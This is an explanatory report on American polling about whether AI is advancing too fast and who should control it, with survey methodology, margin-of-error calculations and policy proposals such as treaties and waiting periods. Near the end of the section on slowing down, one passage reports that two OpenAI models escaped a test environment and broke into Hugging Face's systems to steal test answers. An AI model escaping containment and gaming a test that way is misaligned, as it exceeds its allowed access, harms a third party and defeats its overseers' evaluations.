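# Public Opinion on the Speed of AI Development and on Who Controls It

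## The question, and how surveys try to answer it

Pollsters regularly ask people whether artificial intelligence (AI) is moving too fast and whether they trust those in charge of it. In the United States, most answers to both questions are gloomy. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, found similar results in September. In its *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% chose "too fast" and 39% trusted neither political party to handle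 AI well.

Any slowdown in AI development needs someone to carry it out. A government could order companies to wait, the companies could agree among themselves to hold back, or several states could sign a treaty and send inspectors. Each option gives more power to an actor that many of the same respondents distrust. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast and the government is incompetent might accept a stronger government as the lesser evil, might prefer no slowdown, or might never have considered the two issues together. Pew's percentages do not distinguish among these positions.

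These totals do not show how many people hold both views. Of the adults surveyed, 63% think AI development is too fast and 67% doubt the government. Because those figures add up to 130%, at least 30% must hold both views, and at most 63% can. When the 59% who doubt the companies are included, the totals allow for nobody holding all three views, though that is unlikely. Even when someone does hold all three, their answers do not show what they would give up.

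*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of top AI companies have called for a slowdown in AI development so that regulation can catch up, but that President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage.

### What "speed" and "control" mean

The speed of AI development is how quickly companies build more capable systems, while the speed of adoption is how quickly people and firms take up existing ones. A laboratory can train a much stronger model and keep it in-house, which advances development without increasing adoption. If every laboratory stopped training tomorrow, adoption would probably continue for years as hospitals, schools and haulage firms worked existing models into their routines.

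Respondents may not distinguish between the speed of AI development and the speed of its adoption. Pew asked separately about chatbot use, which is adoption, but on speed it asked only whether AI "is advancing" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. That worry is largely about adoption, but a respondent could naturally express it by saying that AI is advancing "too fast".

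An answer to such a question is a pace judgement, which does not specify a policy. A slowdown policy is a measure meant to delay AI development, such as a pause, a licensing requirement, a waiting period or a ban. These proposals usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, which a few companies build.

Control is a vaguer word than speed, and it covers at least four powers:

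- regulating AI, which means writing the rules and enforcing them;
- operating it, which means running the systems from day to day and deciding who may use them and for what;
- owning it, which means holding the companies, the chips and the trained models, and collecting the profits;
- setting the pace, which means deciding when anyone may train or release the next, stronger system.

One actor can have some of these powers without the others. A government may regulate a model it neither owns nor operates. Where no law restricts them, the companies set the pace by choosing when to train and release models.

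Pew's questions on confidence cover only part of this. Pew asked about the government's ability to regulate the *use* of AI and about companies developing and using it responsibly, but not about whom people would allow to set the pace. AP-NORC's question about which party would do a good job of handling AI could refer to almost any of the four powers. AP-NORC also asked how important it is to keep AI "under human control", but that wording contrasts people with machines and doesn't specify which people.

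Concentration of control is the degree to which power over AI lies with few actors, whether companies, one state or one international body. Some powers over AI can be concentrated while others are spread out. For example, a handful of companies could own all frontier AI while fifty US states each regulated it in their own way. An international body with the sole right to license large training runs would concentrate control over the pace of development without changing who owns the AI. Distrust also differs from a dislike of concentration. A person who thinks the present government is hopeless may still want one strong regulator, while someone who trusts the government may object to any monopoly on principle.

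### From a sample to a population

A pollster questions a few thousand people and draws a conclusion about some 260 million adults. The accuracy of that conclusion depends first on how those people were recruited.

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a chance of selection that the pollster knows, according to *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022) by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. A probability panel is a standing pool of people recruited in this way, whom a pollster can question repeatedly. Pew writes to a random selection of households from the Postal Service's address list and invites the adult with the next birthday. AP-NORC uses a panel called AmeriSpeak. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), which describes its July poll, puts the coverage of the underlying household list at about 97%, and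 recruiters follow up by post, email, telephone and home visits.

An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, such as people who answered an advertisement offering a reward for taking surveys. Nobody knows what chance any given person had of joining. Opt-in panels are also easy to abuse. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy, the centre's head of methods, calculates that a fraudster with five automated accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys. Pew's own panel would yield about $22 a month, since each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month. Some respondents also click through without reading, and they tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". Still, Kennedy grants that opt-in polls can come close to probability polls in measuring what adults as a whole think about a topic.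 They do worse on young adults and on rare behaviours.

This matters for AI because much of the research relies on volunteers. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of AI opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, most of them academic. Of 112 studies, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some effort to make them representative, and 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments.

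Random selection does not guarantee that a random set of people will answer. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), the full version of the February report, gives the losses at each stage. Of the people Pew approached, 12% answered the recruitment survey; 74% of those agreed to join the panel; 40% of the joiners were still active by February 2026; and 87% of the active members in the sample completed the survey. Multiplying these gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. AP-NORC's July figure was 7.4%. If the more than 90% who did not take part think differently about AI from those who did, the poll will be inaccurate, however carefully the pollster drew the addresses.

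Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. If 10 of the 100 people in a poll are under 30, but the true share is 20%, the pollster counts each young respondent twice and each of the other 90 as about 0.89 of a person, which keeps the total at 100. Real polls do this for many traits at once. In July, AP-NORC weighted by age, gender, census division, race or ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. Pew uses more traits, including how often people use the internet, which seems useful in a poll about AI. But weighting can only correct for the traits it includes. If people who fear AI are less willing to fill in online surveys than others of the same age, education and politics, weighting by those traits will still leave them underrepresented.

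### The margin of error, worked through

The margin of sampling error describes how far a poll's result is likely to lie from the figure that the pollster would get by questioning everybody. Pollsters normally state it at the 95% confidence level: in about 95 of 100 such samples the result would fall within the margin. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone answers, the margin for a percentage *p* (written as a fraction) is

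1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The expression is largest when *p* is one half, and pollsters generally report that value. It then simplifies to 98/√*n* percentage points.

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026 and reported a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.1 points. The difference comes from weighting and the design of the sample. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that weighting reduces bias but makes estimates more variable, and that statisticians call this increase in variability the design effect.

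In the poll of 100 people, the ten young respondents now count double, so if one of them changes an answer, the overall result moves by two points instead of one. By a common approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish, the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100² / (10 × 2² + 90 × 0.89²), so the 100 interviews have the precision of about 90. AP-NORC's September poll had a published margin of error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. That implies a design effect of (2.9/2.1)², or about 1.9, so its 2,140 interviews have roughly the precision of 1,140.

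More interviews do not always make a survey much more precise. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 3,040 adults in June and still had a margin of error of 2.8 points. AP-NORC's *June 2026 Methodology* (2026) mentions weighting Jewish adults to their actual share of the population, which suggests that the centre deliberately interviewed more of them than that share would require. Oversampling helps researchers study a small group, but it is an inefficient way to measure opinion in the whole country.

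A margin of error can also be small because the pollster left out the design effect, which accounts for the uncertainty that weighting adds. The Harris Poll (2025) surveyed 2,413 registered voters from opt-in panels, weighted the results on about a dozen traits, and reported a margin of 1.99 points. That is exactly the margin for a simple random sample of that size, with no design effect included.

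| Poll | Interviews | Margin under simple random sampling | Reported margin | Approximate effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1,140 |
| AP-NORC, June 2026 | 3,040 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1,230 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3,750 |
| The Harris Poll, October 2025 | 2,413 | 2.0 | 1.99 | no design effect counted |

The Harris poll's margin of error is not comparable to AP-NORC's, although it is smaller. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) restricts margins of sampling error to probability surveys, because calculating one requires a known chance of selection, which an opt-in panel like Harris's doesn't have.

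Subgroups have wider margins of error than the whole sample. In Pew's survey, 127 people had heard or read nothing at all about AI. Pew gives their effective sample size as 97, which implies a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points in either direction at the 95% confidence level.

The margin also excludes errors from bad wording, from people the pollster could not reach, and from people who refused. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, when only 5% should have, and Morris estimates that the real uncertainty is roughly double the stated figure. Some of that comes from problems specific to elections, such as predicting who will vote, so the doubling does not apply directly to polls on AI. But unlike an election poll, an estimate of the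 share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast cannot be checked against a vote count.

### The forms a question can take

The form of the question also matters, especially for the conflict between speed and control, because some forms never present the two together.

An agree/disagree item presents one statement and asks whether the respondent agrees. For instance, Narrative Strategies asked registered voters whether they agreed that "AI will be the most significant technological change to happen to humanity." Respondents see no rival statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown.

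A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives. Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which voters chose between a careful approach to AI to manage the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* includes a similar choice between strict regulation because of the risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Both questions tie each policy to a reason, so neither option in the Fox News poll fits a voter who wants careful development because it might beat China.

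Some survey questions include a drawback of the policy they ask about. For example, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. This question is also a forced choice, so the two formats can overlap.

In a split-sample experiment, pollsters randomly assign respondents to different wordings of a question. They might ask half the sample whether the government should delay new frontier AI, and ask the other half the same question with the words "even if this gives the government more power over private companies" added. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers beyond sampling error comes from the added words.

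A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between whole proposals whose features vary at random. One plan might delay new models by six months and leave enforcement to the US government, while the other delays them by two years under an international body. From thousands of choices between different pairs, researchers can estimate how much a longer delay and an international enforcer each raise or lower support, without asking anyone directly which matters more to them.

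## How the speed of AI and the concentration of control are connected

A survey question about speed versus control is worth asking only if the two conflict in practice. There are two opposing arguments that they do. One is that fast development leaves control with a few companies or states, so anyone who fears concentrated control should want to slow down. The other is that slowing down itself concentrates control, because somebody needs the power to enforce it.

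On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to do so later. The signatories did not settle who would control these tools.

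### Why speed might concentrate control

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Frontier AI has fixed costs so large that only a few developers can pay them.
2. The leading developer's advantage compounds, because it can use its best model to help build the next one.
3. Legislatures, regulators and courts respond too slowly to intervene.

Fixed costs, such as the cost of training a model, are the same however many customers a developer has. Experts disagree about whether these costs will keep the number of developers small. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the survey, 46% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to stay with a few actors through 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups by then. Brandt and Segal suspect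 that those who expect it to stay with a few actors think progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and that the others expect a technical breakthrough to make frontier models cheap.

The cost of matching a given model falls quickly. Barnett (2023) noted in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. He also cited an estimate from computer vision that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If both trends held for today's models, the cost of matching one would halve about every seven months, and a $100 million training run would cost under $3 million three years later. High fixed costs therefore protect a leading developer only while it keeps moving on to more expensive models.

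Faster AI progress widens the capability gap between a leading developer and one that trails it by a fixed amount of time. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every year. A developer six months behind then has about 70% of the leader's capability. If progress accelerates for both developers and the measure doubles every three months, the same six-month lag leaves the follower with 25%.

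In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If a company's research speed depends on the quality of its own best model, the company with the best model gets further ahead of its competitors over time.

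That only works if the leader keeps its methods secret. Rivals can hire its staff, read its papers or train their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. The blogger Willison recorded that Anthropic called in the summer of 2026 for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", so the copying is evidently large enough to worry a leader. Rivals have also overtaken leaders before. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game. But these reversals are weak evidence about the future, because they mostly happened before AI did much of the research.

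Only 5% of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and almost 70% thought the frontier companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also complained that political institutions move too slowly, comparing them to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello.

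Yet the US government has moved fast when it wanted to. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suspended for several weeks under export controls, and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But the government had no set procedure for such decisions. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that officials were making them through improvised channels, and that Amazon took its concerns about a model to the treasury secretary. The premise that institutions are too slow therefore holds for legislatures and courts, but not always for a government's executive branch. Fast development may shift control to a few officials as well as to a few companies.

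The usual reply to this argument is that competition spreads capability. Developers can publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no company can then withhold from the public. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a study by a European think tank, says such models prevent concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. Those defences may need a capable state. Competition can also spread older capabilities widely while the newest models stay inside a few companies, which is the situation people worried about compounding fear most.

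### Why slowing down might concentrate control

The opposing argument begins with the difficulty of slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. States have the same problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

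A slowdown therefore has to bind everyone, which requires licences, monitoring and penalties. These measures give power to whoever issues the licences, and they may favour the companies that can most easily comply.

David Sacks, who was President Trump's White House AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council on science and technology, argues that the leading AI companies can slow down without government help. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies that they were the leading developers and could simply agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or to create an approval process. He said that market pressure and product liability, which makes companies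 pay for harm their products cause, would discipline them. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Liability also seems unlikely to restrain a company much when it trains a model and uses it only in-house, since that model has no customers who could sue.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that states could hold back out of self-interest, without an authority above them. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each side loses an amount *C* in a catastrophe.

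A simplified calculation shows the mechanism. Take two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of an eventual safe victory, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival, and is certain to win, can expect

0.85 − 0.15*C*.

This is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 2.3, so a state would rather keep to a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. But if the rival is racing, pausing gives up the chance of victory without removing the danger, so racing is still the better choice. Each state would keep to a joint pause only if it could see that the other was doing so, which requires inspection but much less than a world government.

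Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for such a pause currently looks limited. Racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level, and in some cases the leader would pause while the other side raced to overtake it. They also assume only two players, because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. If frontier AI spreads, ownership becomes less concentrated, but an agreement has to cover more parties and is harder to enforce.

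Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how a treaty to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, might be enforced. States would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips, and governments would prohibit some research on algorithms.

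Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an executive council, at first made up of just the United States and China. They want few parties to have a say over changes so that the treaty stays flexible. They admit that the treaty creates some authoritarian risk, but they think the present course creates more. A slowdown under this treaty would concentrate one kind of control, the power to set the pace of AI development.

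In a 2023 essay, Barnett argued that sustaining a pause on AI for more than a few decades might take a global police state, though he admitted he was uncertain. GPT-4 was then the leading model, and campaigners had just called for a six-month pause. He reasoned that as computing gets cheaper, more people could train dangerous systems, so enforcers would have to watch ever smaller operations. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices might cancel the increase within a decade. Stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing small experiments and published papers.

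The central question is therefore how long a pause would last. Enforcers could delay frontier AI for six months by monitoring a few large data centres, but a thirty-year ban would probably have to reach far more people. An argument against an indefinite pause does not necessarily apply to a short one, and Barnett himself was unsure whether a brief pause would do more harm than good.

Other opponents of a pause in 2023 warned that it could concentrate power after it ended. If chips kept improving while governments restricted training, developers could advance suddenly once the restrictions were lifted, and whoever did so first might gain enormous power. They also expected a pause to push research underground or into countries with looser rules, and to leave safety researchers studying weak models. Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to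 teach researchers much, but he thinks today's models are capable enough to make extra time valuable.

Barnett's view that the evidence for catastrophe was abstract is also out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. His point about the cost of enforcement still holds, because it does not depend on how GPT-4 behaved.

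### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains how certification could have this effect even if everyone means well, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex process, and start-ups do not. David Sacks thinks that Anthropic, at least, intends this effect. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he repeated in August that Amodei's strategy was "regulatory capture", built on fear of AI's risks.

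In October, Sacks gave a more specific example. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he objected to a draft bill he attributes to Anthropic, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier. Sacks said the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies. The price of compute supports his prediction. Barnett put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at about $1 million in 2023, so 10²⁵ would have cost roughly $10 million, and the price keeps falling.

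If lawmakers raised the threshold every year to spare small companies, they would also exempt increasingly dangerous models. Scher and colleagues point out that algorithms improve too, so a model trained with the same amount of computation becomes more capable over time.

Karpf also fears capture, but he wants more government enforcement. In September Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access that employees have, and he cited the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices and earns a fifth as much as the employees nearby will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts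 it audited before both collapsed.

Sacks and Karpf both suspect regulatory capture but propose opposite remedies, so that suspicion is not in itself an argument against slowing AI development. It is a reason to examine who writes a rule, who pays the inspectors, and whether the rule costs the leading companies less than their rivals.

### Amodei's November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that can be put to that test. It rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. This time they would be legal requirements, which meets part of Karpf's objection. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its training, internal use and commercial release. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later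 ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The power to block training greatly expands state control, and the testing requirements could burden small developers if the law reached them. The waiting period, however, falls hardest on the company with the strongest new model, because it stops that company from extending its lead for two or three months while rivals catch up. So in principle, the plan would concentrate the power to set the pace of AI development in an agency while spreading capability among companies.

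Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a 60 to 90 day wait beginning in January 2027. Even on the generous assumption that the wait applied to every small improvement, it delayed the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. He supports the wait but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China.

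### Slowing down without concentrating control

Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a plan for such a deal that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that delayed superintelligence until 2040. Companies would make their research public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, said in Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

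The plan is designed to reduce the compounding lead in two ways. Publication removes the leader's secrets, and slower progress at the frontier shrinks the capability gap that any given lag produces. Even with this slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

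Someone must still verify the slowdown, and dozens of companies near the frontier are harder to monitor than five. The paper also acknowledges political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Ownership and operation of AI would be spread widely, but the power to set its pace would depend on an agreement between major powers.

Another reply is to limit the enforcer's powers by law. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The US government already holds back models under few published rules, so a statute could narrow officials' discretion, though how much would depend on its wording. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm",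 a phrase that could be read narrowly or broadly. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies.

Lawmakers could also put expiry dates on AI restrictions. Barnett notes that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. But Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was supposed to last three months, became part of a permanent phase-out. He expected an AI pause to be more like Germany's if it ended only when companies proved their systems safe, because they might never manage to. A law that lapses unless the legislature renews it avoids this problem, although the legislature can keep renewing it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has no fixed end date and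 would last until the risks were under control. Amodei's waiting period would end separately for each model unless the agency extended it.

### Speed and concentration as separate choices

CFG's study sorts its scenarios for the future of AI by the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Policy proposals can be sorted in a similar way. Scher and colleagues mention a rival strategy that is fast and concentrated, in which one side races ahead while slowing its opponents. Sacks favors fast and dispersed development. He warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) against restricting access to the most advanced American models, and he opposes an approval regime, though he would let companies slow down voluntarily.

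The table sorts proposals by what their supporters intend, but the results could differ. A race without licences could still end with one company far ahead, and the verified slowdown could fail to spread control if companies hid their research. "Control" in the columns means the power to own and operate frontier AI or to set its pace, whichever the proposal mainly affects.

| | Control concentrated | Control dispersed |
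|---|---|---|
| Faster | One side races ahead and slows its opponents, a strategy that Scher and colleagues reject | Sacks: broad access to models and product liability, with no approval regime, as Constantin and Axios report |
| Slower | The treaty by Scher and colleagues: a council led by the United States and China restricts training and research | The AI Futures Project plan: a verified slowdown, public research and dozens of companies near the frontier |

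## What people mean when they say AI is moving too fast

A headline announcing that Americans want to slow AI down may rest on any of four different findings:

- a pace judgement, where people say that AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right;
- surprise, where they say that it is developing faster than they expected;
- a wish for care, where they prefer a careful approach to a rapid one;
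- support for a slowdown policy, such as a pause or a ban.

People can give any one of these answers without the others. An engineer who in 2020 predicted today's models may not be surprised by them and still think they came too soon. A hospital manager may want AI companies to test their products better and have no view on the pace of the industry. Only support for a slowdown policy bears directly on the treaties, licences and waiting periods that governments might adopt, but none of the pollsters below told respondents that enforcing a slowdown would require giving somebody more power.

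### Pace judgements

In the most recent poll on the pace of AI, conducted by AP-NORC on September 24–28, 2026, 64% of Americans answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

YouGov (2026), whose panel members volunteer and are paid for their answers, polled 1,549 adult citizens for *The Economist* on May 9–11. Asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?", 71% said it was moving too fast. In another poll three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and 65% chose "too quickly".

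The lowest figure comes from a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,005 registered voters on January 23–26, which asked about the *use* of AI in the United States, and therefore about adoption. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, gives the exact result as 59% too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer | Too fast, among those who gave an opinion |
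|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

Much of the spread comes from whether people could say they didn't know. YouGov offered no such option in early May. When it added one, 12% chose it, while "too fast" fell by six points, "right pace" by five and "too slowly" by one. So people without a firm view seem to have split almost evenly between "too fast" and "right pace" when they had to choose. This inference is rough because YouGov also changed the wording and questioned different people, and each poll had a stated margin of error of 3.5 points.

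Excluding undecided respondents, 71% to 75% of people in the Pew and both YouGov polls said AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% in the Fox News poll and 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Fox News and AP-NORC also found more people who thought it was moving too slowly, at 6% and 8%, compared with 1% or 2% in the other polls. Both asked specifically about AI in the United States. Naming the country may remind people of the race with China, and those afraid of losing it have a reason to answer "too slow". But the polls also differ in other ways. Fox News, for example, interviewed only registered voters, mostly by telephone.

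Journalists sometimes infer more from these answers than respondents said. Draeger wrote that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Fox News had asked two separate questions, one about the pace of AI and one about confidence in the government, which 63% said they lacked. A voter could easily think AI is moving too fast because of job losses, and separately think the government is incompetent at everything.

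People who say AI is moving "too fast" usually don't mean that it will kill everyone. In its second May poll, YouGov asked whether people agreed that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Since 65% of the same respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, at least 43% of respondents thought so without agreeing with the claim about extinction. Many of them also did not find AI especially clever. Among all respondents, 43% thought it currently reasons worse than humans, and 17% thought it reasons better.

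### Surprise

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on March 19–23. In the poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast.

People who say AI is moving faster than they expected are comparing its pace with a forecast, which doesn't show whether they think the pace is good. Someone delighted by a new cancer treatment could say AI is moving faster than expected, while someone who has feared AI for years could say it is on schedule. In the same poll, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, so at least 29% were concerned without finding the pace faster than expected.

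Surprise is also a poor measure of how opinion changes over time. People revise their expectations as they read the news, so the share who are surprised could fall even if AI is accelerating and people are no more content with its pace.

### A careful approach or a rapid one

Pollsters find the largest majorities when they ask about developing AI carefully. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a Harris poll in which 77% of respondents wanted companies to take their time with AI and avoid errors, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes.

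In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, 8 in 10 similarly chose careful AI development, while 2 in 10 chose moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

Both polls gave people two options and no middle one, so anyone content with the present pace had to pick one of the two, and few people will choose an option that involves mistakes. Unlike most polls, the Harris question includes a downside of going slowly, but only as a delay to unnamed breakthroughs. A respondent whose mother has Alzheimer's disease might answer differently if the question mentioned a delayed treatment for it.

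A wish for care also doesn't show how much delay people would accept. Companies could take more care by testing each model for an extra month, or by hiring more testers and releasing it on the same day. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% picked "cautious" and 47% picked "concerned". People who feel cautious may still want AI development to continue, with safeguards.

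Two Fox News polls taken six weeks apart suggest that thinking AI is moving too fast and wanting a careful approach are different attitudes. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour the careful approach. In January, the older voters were more likely to think that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Differences between the questions are a likelier explanation than a reversal of opinion between the generations in six weeks. The December question set caution against competition with China, which may matter more to older voters, while the January question was about using AI, which younger voters do more.

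### Support for a slowdown policy

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, published a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe.

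These are large majorities for real policies, but respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both, although the two contradict each other. Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks, including human extinction. If they rated these before the policies, as the order of the published results suggests, they had dangers in mind that a person answering a general poll might not.

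Bryson Gillette also asked people how companies should develop "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. 64% wanted it either never or only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. That includes the 30% who said never. The rest would accept the technology once the condition was met, so they favored a temporary pause. But nobody told them how long proving safety might take, and if companies could never do it, the pause would amount to a ban.

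The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, runs a nationally representative US survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in the 2023 survey, 63% of Americans supported banning AI that is smarter than humans and 69% supported banning sentient AI.

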